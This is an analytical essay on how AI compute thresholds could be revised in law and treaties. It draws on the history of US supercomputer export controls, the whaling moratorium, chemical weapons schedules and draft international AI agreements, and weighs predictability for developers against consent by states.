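Developers and states need to know where a threshold will be when they act, however honestly a technical body sets it. Predictability here means what a developer or state can know about whether a rule will cover it, and how early. It may be unsure where the line will be on a given date, or which side of the line its own model will be on. If a compute threshold halves every January, anyone can work out where it will be in 2030. A threshold set at the skill of an expert biologist stays fixed, but a developer cannot be sure which side its next model will be on until somebody tests it.

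### Why rules should be predictable

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained the value of predictable rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964) with a story about a well-meaning king called Rex. Rex fails to make law in eight ways, which include keeping his rules secret, applying them to past actions, writing them so badly that nobody understands them, and changing them so often that his subjects cannot adjust. Fuller concluded that rules should be clear, prospective and reasonably stable, and that officials should act as the rules say they will. He argued that a government that expects people to follow rules owes them a fair chance to do so. A developer does not have that chance if a limit on training takes effect after the training has finished.

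European Union law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable. EU law also protects legitimate expectations. A Dutch farmer named Mulder had accepted a payment to stop selling milk for five years. A new quota system then gave him no quota, because it was based on sales from a year in which he had sold none. In 1988 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the system could not penalise him for keeping his promise.

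But the court has also held that businesses cannot expect a rule to stay the same if EU institutions have discretion to change it. Article 51 of the AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10^25 threshold, so a company would have little basis for complaint just because the number changed. It would have a better case if the Commission had given it a specific assurance or applied the new number to past conduct.

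Supporters of movable thresholds reply that an outdated threshold can also make regulation unpredictable, because officials find other ways to deal with the models it misses. Anthropic could not have predicted from California's threshold that the US government would put export controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in 2026. Fuller's principles support both this reply and the case for stability, because he also wanted officials to keep to the announced rules, which is harder when a legislature never updates its threshold.

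### One training run under five designs

Suppose a developer plans to start a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 and release the model that October. At the efficiency of Llama 3.1's training and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $49 million. The table shows what the developer could know under one version of each design, ignoring any revenue test.

| Rule | Before training, January 2027 | After training, at release in October 2027 | A year after release |
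|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | Exempt, unless legislators change the law | Exempt, and any bill to change this is public | Exempt, unless a new law has lowered the line |
| Indexed: 10^26 FLOP, falling sixfold a year on a preset schedule | Exempt now, but the line will reach this model in early September | Covered, with the line at 2.6 × 10^25 | Covered, with the line at 4.3 × 10^24 |
| Delegated: 10^25 FLOP, which a regulator may revise | Covered now, but a revision could exempt it before release | Knows the current line and any change already adopted | Depends on decisions that nobody could know in January 2027 |
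| Frontier-relative: within ten points of the best score | Cannot know its own score or its rivals' | Knows its own score, but a rival's release could exempt it | Probably exempt, if the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year |
| Human-baseline: matches a skilled researcher | Knows the test but not the result | Knows the result, unless the trial was inconclusive | Same result, unless new tools have made the model more capable |

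Of the three movable lines, the indexed line moves the most, but it is the only one the developer can calculate in January. The developer loses this advantage if the formula uses a new estimate of algorithmic progress each year. Under the human-baseline rule, the developer has to spend $49 million before it can find out whether its model is over the line.

Predictability also depends on which way the threshold can move. Under the FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule, this developer would know in January that only Congress could bring it under the law. A delegated threshold can therefore be nearly as predictable as a fixed one for companies below it.

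If crossing the line were prohibited, moving it late could cost the developer the whole $49 million. A movable red line therefore needs stronger protections than a movable threshold that only triggers duties.

### Fourteen years of computer limits

The United States has long experience revising a compute threshold. In the 1990s it required licences to export high-performance computers, which foreign governments could use to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The threshold was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), so it measured how fast a machine could work, whereas an AI threshold counts the total operations in a training run.

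*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992, when only a few supercomputers existed and American companies made almost all of them. In 1996 the government divided countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no licences, while Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the later argument concerned Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and the table gives the Tier 3 limits from 1996 onward.

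| Date | Licence needed above | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Few supercomputers existed |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Newer machines and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A study thought machines up to 7,000 would soon be uncontrollable |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military ones from January 2000 | Multi-processor business computers were coming |
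| Announced February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | A promised six-monthly review |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Widespread commercial availability |
| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard for control |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Manufacturers forecast powerful new servers |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A new measure of performance |

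The limit roughly doubled every year on average between 1992 and 2002, but it rose in bursts. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and the limit then rose 27-fold in less than three years.

Officials mostly justified increases by pointing to what foreign buyers could already obtain or soon could. For the 1996 limits, they relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. It concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common for governments to control, and that the same would be true of machines up to 7,000 MTOPS by 1997.

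*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the study had no empirical evidence for this conclusion. GAO's own enquiries suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Officials had not analysed what those countries might do with faster computers. They also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 if machines twice as fast were uncontrollable.

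The new limits cut licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But an exporter now had to decide for itself whether a buyer in China was civilian or military, and sometimes only the government had the information needed to tell. Companies' obligations were therefore often unclear, even though the numerical limits were clear. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

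### Congress adds a waiting period

In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. The sale could go ahead if no official objected within ten days. The president could raise the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report covering foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security.

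By 1999 ordinary computers were approaching these limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* put desktop machines with Intel's Pentium III chip at about 1,300 MTOPS and predicted chips above 5,000 MTOPS the next year. President Clinton announced higher limits on 1 July. The White House hoped to replace "ad hoc judgments" with an approach that took account of which mass-produced chips nobody could control, but the Defense Department refused to let an index raise the limits automatically.

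The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian licence limit immediately, on 3 August. Its changes to the military limit and the notice level took effect on 23 January 2000, after Congress's 180-day waiting period.

Apple launched its Power Mac G4 during the wait and advertised it as a supercomputer too powerful to export. The August rule let companies sell such machines to civilian buyers in Tier 3 after giving notice, so Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* overstates the restriction when it describes a Pentagon ban on sales in 50 countries. Still, a personal computer was subject to national security checks for months after the government had decided it was harmless.

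The administration also promised to review the limits every six months and said it expected to raise the Tier 2 limit to between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS at the first review. This gave exporters a non-binding forecast, much like the one Erben and colleagues suggested for the EU. The administration then chose a limit of 33,000, which was within the forecast range.

The next changes were harder to follow. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) required companies to report shipments to Tier 3 of computers above 6,500 MTOPS if exported between 23 January and 13 August 2000, above 12,500 if exported from then until 25 February 2001, and above 28,000 if exported later. Companies had to track three levels in little more than a year, but they could always tell from the export date which one applied.

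Computer companies wanted Congress to cut its six-month waiting period to 30 days. GAO's Harold Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in May 2000 that 30 days would be too short for Congress, although GAO's auditors did not need the full six months (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). Congress settled on 60 days that autumn, a compromise the industry had accepted, according to Baumgartner's *Computer Export Controls* (2005).

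### A failed forecast and a new measure

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was the least well supported. The government justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was producing such a server by May. The prediction had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department had not done a formal study to check it. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the US military's computing needs.

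Johnson had warned about this reasoning at the 2000 hearing, saying that officials were setting limits by anticipated sales instead of actual ones. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, called the result a self-fulfilling prophecy because American manufacturers could raise the limit by planning faster machines. An AI regulator that raised its threshold because many companies planned to cross it would be open to the same objection.

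Officials changed the limit far more readily than the measure it was based on. The Stanford study called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. In December 2000 GAO called it "outdated and invalid" and reported that countries could get around the limits by linking slower machines together. The government did not replace MTOPS until 2006, after raising the limit seven times.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted short calculations that cheap chips could do quickly, which overstated some machines' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The new measure counted only high-precision calculations and gave more weight to vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to many numbers at once:

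adjusted performance = weight × trillions of high-precision operations per second

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, because the government considered vector processors more useful for weapons work. A machine that performed a trillion such operations per second therefore scored 0.9 with vector processors, above the limit of 0.75, but only 0.3 with other processors.

The change itself created work. To convert smaller limits elsewhere in the regulations, officials found a chip close to each old limit, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up. While doing this, they noticed a figure of 500 MTOPS that they had overlooked in several earlier revisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected four errors in the new rule eight days after publishing it and published more corrections in March 2007.

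GAO was still not satisfied. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006), it reported that it could not find out why officials had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives, because they had not documented the steps. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, only one would still need a licence.

### Was revision too slow or too frequent?

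Slow revision seems to have been worse for exporters. At a March 1999 hearing, published as the House Committee on International Relations' *Hearing on a New Act for a New World Order* (2000), Congressman Donald Manzullo warned that the 2,000 MTOPS line could drive the 13 largest American computer makers to Europe and Asia within a year. The government raised the line before anyone could test his prediction, but the sums at stake look modest. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American computer exports to China in 2004 at $780 million, about 3 per cent of the total. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. These figures leave out sales that companies never attempted because of the rules, so they probably understate the cost.

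Frequent revision burdened exporters mainly with paperwork, because every change to the main limit was an increase. An increase could make a forbidden sale lawful, but never the reverse, and the industry lobbied for the increases.

Frequent revision could have harmed national security by letting Russia and China buy faster machines without a licence. GAO repeatedly complained that officials had not assessed this danger, but it made much the same complaint about the changes of 1996 and 2006 as about the quick ones between them. The 2006 change came four years after the previous one and followed a two-year review, yet the decision was still not properly documented. Weak analysis was therefore probably a larger problem than frequent revision.

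This is encouraging for an AI threshold that only rises, but we can infer much less from it about one that falls as methods improve. If the computer limit had been falling in 2000, a company designing a 20,000 MTOPS server for Chinese customers could have lost its market before shipping the first machine.

### Ways to limit the cost

Legislators could first specify which date determines the line that applies to a model. In the indexed example, the line was above the model when training began and below it at release. If the law applied the line in force at the start of training, the developer would know its position before it spent any money. But developers could then start large runs just before the line fell. A deadline for finishing the run would limit this.

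A notice period delays each change by a set time. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.3 during 60 days' notice and 2.4 during 180. Notice matters much more when the line falls than when it rises, because a company that gains an exemption seldom needs time to prepare. The United States, for instance, raised its licence limits for civilian buyers immediately. An AI law could likewise relax requirements immediately and impose new ones after 60 days.

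Fixed revision dates tell companies when a change can happen, though not how large it will be. A developer with a four-month training run could start just after a January revision and finish before the one in July. But after a breakthrough in February, the regulator would have to wait five months or use an emergency power, and using that power would make the dates less reliable. A government can also easily drop a promise to hold reviews. After July 1999, the Clinton administration announced changes at intervals of seven, six and five months. The next change came a year later under President Bush, and the one after that came four years later.

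Limits on the size of each step work well with fixed dates. Suppose a line of 10^26 FLOP can fall by at most half every January and July. It could fall no lower than 5 × 10^25 in July 2027 and 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2028, so the developer in the example would know from the start that its model would be exempt at release. But the line can then fall only fourfold a year. If methods improve sixfold a year, it will be 1.5 times too high after one year and 2.25 times too high after two.

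Exempting models already trained from later changes to the threshold would give developers more predictability. The EU's AI Act has a temporary version of this exemption, which gave developers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply. A permanent exemption would be risky, because a dangerous old model can do as much harm as a new one. Legislators could instead protect developers from penalties for past training, while still requiring them to secure the model's weights.

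They would also need to decide when an old model becomes a new one. The computer rules required notice, and later a licence, before a company exported parts it knew would upgrade an earlier machine past the limit. Similarly, a protected AI model could lose its protection once further training took its total compute above the current line.

With an advance ruling, a developer describes its plans and the regulator gives a binding answer before training. This would help most with questions such as whether a teacher model's compute counts. For a capability threshold, the regulator could approve only the test in advance. Each ruling takes staff time, and while the ruling is in force the regulator cannot apply new evidence to that developer.

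An agency can also issue rulings without consulting officials who ought to be involved. American exporters could ask the Commerce Department how it classified a product, and the classification determined whether they needed a licence. Robert Lieberman, of the Defense Department inspector general's office, told the Senate committee in 2000 that Commerce had received thousands of these requests over three years and referred only 12 to Defense. An AI regulator could publish a summary of each ruling and give the ruling an expiry date.

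Legislators could also create a band below the main line where developers only have to report. If reporting began at 10^25 FLOP and the full duties at 10^26, the developer in the example would send in a description of its run and continue. If the upper line later fell to 2 × 10^25, the regulator would already know about the model, and the developer would know it was close to the line. The band would barely slow the regulator, which could move the upper line as quickly as before. But it would extend some paperwork to smaller companies, as Sacks feared.

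The American notice system for computers was such a band, and it usefully treated ten days without an official reply as approval. Follow-up was weak. GAO found in 1998 that the US government's information on exports above 2,000 MTOPS was incomplete. By January 2002, officials had about 700 overdue inspections of exported computers in China, where the Chinese government controlled the schedule. Some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

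## Does a state still consent to a line that others can move?

A government that gets six months' notice of a lower compute limit can prepare for it, but notice does not mean that the government has agreed to the limit, particularly if it voted against the change.

Treaties are usually thought to bind states because states consent to them. No world legislature can impose laws on states, so most of a state's international obligations come from its own promises. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will". Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a non-party without its consent.

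Suppose a treaty lets two-thirds of its parties change its training limit, and they lower it from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP over one state's objection. Some lawyers would say the state accepted the new limit when it ratified the voting rule, while others would say it accepted 10^25, the only limit its parliament saw.

### What ratification covers

Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, is close to the first answer. She argues that the flexible procedures in environmental treaties stretch the law without departing significantly from consent, though she goes on to ask whether they should depart from it. A government could read the procedure before ratifying, bargain for a different one, or stay out. A shareholder who loses a vote at a company meeting is in much the same position. But this argument would equally justify a clause that let a majority impose any AI rule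 at all, and few parliaments would regard ratifying such a clause as agreement to everything that followed.

In *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, Bodansky (1999) expected legitimacy to become a central issue in environmental law as authority moved from national governments to international bodies. He distinguished specific consent, which a state gives to a particular rule, from general consent, which it gives to an institution that will make rules later. General consent justifies less as the institution's decisions become more consequential and the original agreement ages. On his view, a state's original ratification could easily support lowering a threshold from 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but would give much weaker support to a reduction that closed the country's only AI laboratory.

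Jutta Brunnée, another international lawyer, shifted attention from ratification to what happens afterwards. Treaty conferences, the regular meetings at which the parties manage an agreement, spread after 1972 and were meant to make that management more efficient and flexible, according to Fitzmaurice (2023). In *COPing with Consent* (2002), Brunnée argued that formal consent only partly explains why states treat the conferences' decisions as binding, and that taking part in the argument over a rule and coming to share an understanding of the problem can matter as much. She and Stephen Toope later used Lon Fuller's eight requirements to judge whether international rules deserve obedience. A state that had no part in the discussion would have little reason to accept the result, even if the treaty allowed it.

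Other scholars start from the harm that a right to refuse can do. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, challenges the conventional attachment to consent. The states that gain most from damaging a shared good, such as a stable climate, have the strongest reason to refuse rules that protect it. Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, is more selective. Binding states without their agreement solves the problem of too few taking part, but often leads to noncompliance by those that never agreed. Helfer found that it can reduce both problems when complying is a state's best choice whatever the others do. Otherwise, states still have an incentive to break the rule.

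Whether AI meets Helfer's condition depends on what governments believe. If they think superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, each is better off not building it even if a rival tries, and a majority could safely bind a reluctant minority. If they think the winner of a race would gain a lasting military advantage, a state that lost the vote would have a strong reason to continue development in secret. A government's vote against a lower limit is some evidence that it holds the second belief.

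Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined whether states had turned away from consent in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. Formal international law had mostly kept its consent rules, but states increasingly bypassed it through informal arrangements and unilateral measures that powerful countries dominated. A strict consent rule in an AI treaty might therefore do little to protect weaker states, because a government that controls the supply of chips can impose conditions without a treaty.

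### The whaling vote of 1982

The 1946 whaling convention puts catch limits in a schedule, which a commission of the parties can change by a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. A government that objects in time is exempt from the change. In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. The majority was 78 per cent, and the motion would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

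The whaling states had accepted this procedure, but the commission's membership had more than doubled since the mid-1970s, and most of the new members did not hunt whales. The convention's stated aims include the orderly development of the whaling industry, and the commission's scientists had not recommended a blanket ban.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban on commercial whaling. Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, then continued whaling under a clause that permits it for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987, while Norway used its objection to resume in 1993. Iceland had voted against the ban, but its parliament decided by a single vote not to object.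 Iceland left the convention in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the ban.

The commission had promised to reconsider the ban by 1990, but restoring catch limits takes the same three-quarters majority as removing them. In 2018, Japan proposed a way to return to commercial whaling, but the proposal failed by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

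Legally, prior consent covers all of this, since every party had accepted both the voting rule and the right to object. Bodansky's view better explains the decades of resistance, because whaling states had joined an agreement to manage an industry and later found that it had closed the industry. The American threat fits what Krisch described, because Japan kept its right to object but a stronger state made using it too damaging. The ban still largely worked, since commercial whaling shrank to a few countries. Whale populations can also recover while Norway takes several hundred animals a year, but an AI prohibition would fail if even one state objected.

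### Nerve agents in 2019

The addition of Novichok-type agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules bound all 193 parties, with no right to opt out. Russia opposed the Western proposal and submitted its own, which listed five groups of chemicals. It later dropped one group that other states disputed, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

This change was easier to accept than the whaling ban for two reasons. The convention already prohibited making or using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the schedules listed it, so listing mainly added duties to declare the chemicals and allow inspections. The agents also have almost no peaceful use, so hardly any company lost business.

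Agreement on the list did not end the use of such weapons. In August 2020, about two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The organisation that runs the convention identified a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. Western governments blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

An AI limit would be harder than either case because it could close a valuable industry, like the whaling ban, and would leave little room for exemptions, like the chemical lists. Consensus on nerve agents took a year of bargaining, which would also be too long for an AI limit if methods improved several-fold in that time.

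### What a legislature can approve in advance

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, by 74 votes to 26, it required the president to submit any later amendment for its approval. It also required an American representative to attend every amendment conference and vote. Under the convention, a single negative vote defeats an amendment, so the United States could block any amendment until the Senate approved it. The Senate's condition did not cover the simplified procedure for technical changes, and the nerve agents were added to the schedules without a Senate vote.

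Congress has also approved future changes to a treaty's limits, but only those that tighten them. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances if the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster schedule. A slower schedule would not by itself relax the statute. An AI law could include a similar provision. Without one, a lower treaty limit might bind the United States internationally while an American company remained free under domestic law to continue its training run.

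Germany's Constitutional Court has considered how much later change a parliament's original approval of a treaty covers. In 1999 NATO adopted a strategy that included operations beyond defending its members, and opponents argued that this amounted to a new treaty. The court disagreed in 2001, ruling that the government could develop the alliance within the programme that parliament had approved, but needed a new vote to go beyond it. The court was stricter in 2009, when it considered clauses that let EU governments change some of the EU's decision-making rules without a full treaty revision. It ruled that Germany's representative could agree to certain changes, such as replacing unanimity with majority voting, only if parliament had first passed a law allowing it, and that parliament's silence did not count as approval.

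By this reasoning, a parliament could approve a compute limit together with a stated range of future values. It would find it harder to approve an open power to restrict "dangerous AI research", because nobody could tell which later decisions fell within the programme. Instructions to a government's representative help only if that representative has a vote, and some AI treaty drafts do not provide one.

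### Who moves the line in AI drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. The "Pause Button" white paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), would halt training runs above a compute limit, and mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example of the ceilings in regulatory proposals. Belfield models two institutions on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relies on devices in AI chips that enforce agreed rules.

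| Proposal | Who moves the line | Direction | What a dissenting state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The head of a technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together | Either | The two can each veto; others can make recommendations or withdraw |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An expert panel | Mainly down, as methods improve | The discussion of thresholds sets out no procedure |
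| Belfield | Governments that harmonise their domestic rules through an agency | Up, as the largest training runs grow | Keep its own rules and lose access to advanced chips |
| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Member states, by some form of consensus | Either | Refuse to agree, or make chips without the devices if it can |

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's director-general can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research if inaction would pose a security risk. A change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either can restore the old limit by withholding approval. However, the article that grants the power does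 not prevent the director-general from reissuing the same change as soon as it lapses.

Other parties have no vote at any stage. The council may invite some of them to its debates, and any party may recommend amendments, but the council can reject them. Amendments to the treaty's text take effect once the council's members agree, whereas ordinarily an amendment binds only the states that join it.

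Suppose France joins, and a French company is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the director-general lowers the limit to 5 × 10^23. The company has to stop that day. If the United States and China confirm the change, France can only withdraw. To do so, it must decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Even then, other states could take "protective actions" against it, up to military strikes, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to develop superintelligence.

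Scher and colleagues defend the small council because the treaty can respond faster when a change needs fewer parties, and because no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers. The council could also admit other states with significant power over AI development. The two arguments are good reasons for giving the United States and China a veto, but they do not explain why the remaining parties should have no vote. A treaty could require a majority of them to confirm a change within, say, 60 days, while an emergency limit stayed in force.

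Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the limit quickly, and cite the European Commission's delegated powers as an example. Their panel would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed, and would keep a substantial safety margin. But in the European system, a parliament and a council of governments can object to each change, and a world treaty would need to create an equivalent check.

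Their plan also makes consent matter more, because it is meant to make violations technically infeasible through compute caps built into chips and licences that chips need to keep working. Under most treaties, a government that rejects a decision can refuse to carry it out and accept the diplomatic consequences, but it cannot do so if its chips stop working above the new limit. Under the hardware proposal in the table, only the few countries able to produce advanced chips independently could still refuse.

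Belfield proposes that an international agency develop safety standards for frontier AI, starting from the work of national AI safety institutes and summits. Under a separate agreement, participating countries would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that failed to meet the standards. A state could regain access by complying. The threat is serious because advanced chips go out of date quickly and so are hard to stockpile.

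Suppose a forbidden model would be worth $30 billion to a state, and losing chip imports would cost it $100 billion. Complying pays if the chance of getting caught is above 30 per cent. If the state makes most of its own chips and would lose only $20 billion, complying never pays. The plan therefore puts most pressure on countries that import their chips. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the arrangement unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Because a handful of allied countries control the chip supply chain, the plan needs active participation only from them. Other countries could formally refuse, but they would not control how much they lost by refusing.

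### Tightening, loosening and leaving the limit alone

Lowering a limit narrows what a state may do, and it can also bring inspectors to places they had no reason to visit before. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. At that rate, 32 chips could reach a limit of 10^24 in about a year, but if the limit fell to 10^23, four chips could break it in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the threshold falls. A vote to lower the limit tenfold may therefore commit states to searching ordinary offices, an obligation their parliaments might never have considered.

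Raising a limit can take away protection that a state bargained for, even though it imposes no new duty and so seems to need less consent. A state may have closed its own AI programme in return for its rivals' restraint. If the others vote to raise the limit, that state can keep a stricter rule at home, but its rivals are no longer bound by the old limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could block such a change but Brazil could not.

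A limit that is too high is also harder to correct than one that is too low. Barnett points out that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody may be able to verify that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a few. This supports letting a small body lower a prohibition threshold temporarily while requiring much wider agreement to raise it. The whaling ban shows the drawback of that arrangement, since the parties promised to reconsider it within years and it is still in force after four decades.

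Leaving the number alone also changes the original bargain, because training methods improve. If they become six times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce after two years what once took 3.6 × 10^25. A state that ratified to keep others from reaching a certain capability could argue that lowering the limit carries out what it agreed to, while a state that ratified because 10^24 left room for its own laboratory could argue that lowering it breaks the agreement. Drafters can reduce this dispute by stating in the treaty whether states are consenting to the number itself or to the level of capability it represents.

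### When the leader's progress moves the line

A frontier-relative line changes states' duties without any vote. The United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, by an estimate Finke cites. If the best score on a capability index rises by 14 points a year, that lead equals about 8 points. A treaty requiring inspection of every model within ten points of the best would cover both countries' leading models. If the American lead grew to nine months, or 10.5 points, China's best model would drop out, and only American models would be inspected. If the gap narrowed again, China's duties would return because of what companies in another country had done.

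If the treaty instead banned only models well ahead of the current best, the threshold would rise as the leader advanced, and a state that had joined to stop the models originally banned would have no meeting at which to object. Neither general nor specific consent fits this well, because the state has agreed to a line that moves with the work of its rival's engineers, who have no duty to explain themselves to it. The parties could restore some control by using the frontier only as evidence. Their technical body would propose a numerical line based on the latest measurements, and the line would change only if the parties adopted the proposal.

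### Safeguards for consent

A mandate that caps each year's change and sets a floor brings general consent closest to specific consent. If the floor is 10^23 FLOP, a parliament can debate that figure before it ratifies, since it is the strictest limit the country could face without another vote. But a limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year would reach the floor in just over two years. The parties would then need a new ratification to go lower, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

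Double majorities protect groups of states rather than individual ones. All seven countries that voted against the whaling ban had whaling industries, and a rule that also required a majority of whaling states would have defeated it. In an AI treaty, requiring a separate majority of states without frontier developers would give those states a say they don't have in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would not protect an individual country if both groups wanted to close its laboratory.

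Letting a state opt out of a prohibition entirely is too dangerous, but a state could have a right to delay. It might get 90 days to contest a lower limit, during which its companies could keep the chips and data for a suspended training run but could not continue it. The technical body would have to answer the objection in writing. This would give the state a hearing without giving it an advantage over states that complied at once.

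A right to withdraw preserves consent only if a state can use it in practice. Finke recommends four months' notice, long enough for the parties to stay ahead of an outside state that has started to build the facilities for a training run at the limit. That is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets 12 months, which would give the remaining parties more time to make sure the departing state could not build dangerous AI. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention, states ordinarily cannot withdraw from a treaty that lacks such a clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to it. The convention also lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only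 if the parties did not foresee the change. A government could hardly use this exception against a lower limit if the treaty included a procedure for lowering it.

With periodic reaffirmation, governments decide whether to consent again after seeing how the others use their powers. Finke proposes a five-year agreement. If the parties could not agree by then on conditions for relaxing the limit, they could extend it by two years or end it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and schedules a review conference every three years. An expiry date gives reluctant states a real choice, but companies that expect the treaty to expire can prepare to race as soon as it ends.

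The parties could instead let only the power to revise the limit expire. If they failed to renew that power, the last limit would stay in force and any further change would need ratification. No state could then end the prohibition just by refusing to renew. But the same limit would permit more capable models each year, so a state that wanted a weaker treaty would still gain by blocking renewal. A schedule of further reductions, approved by parliaments at the start, would remove much of that advantage.
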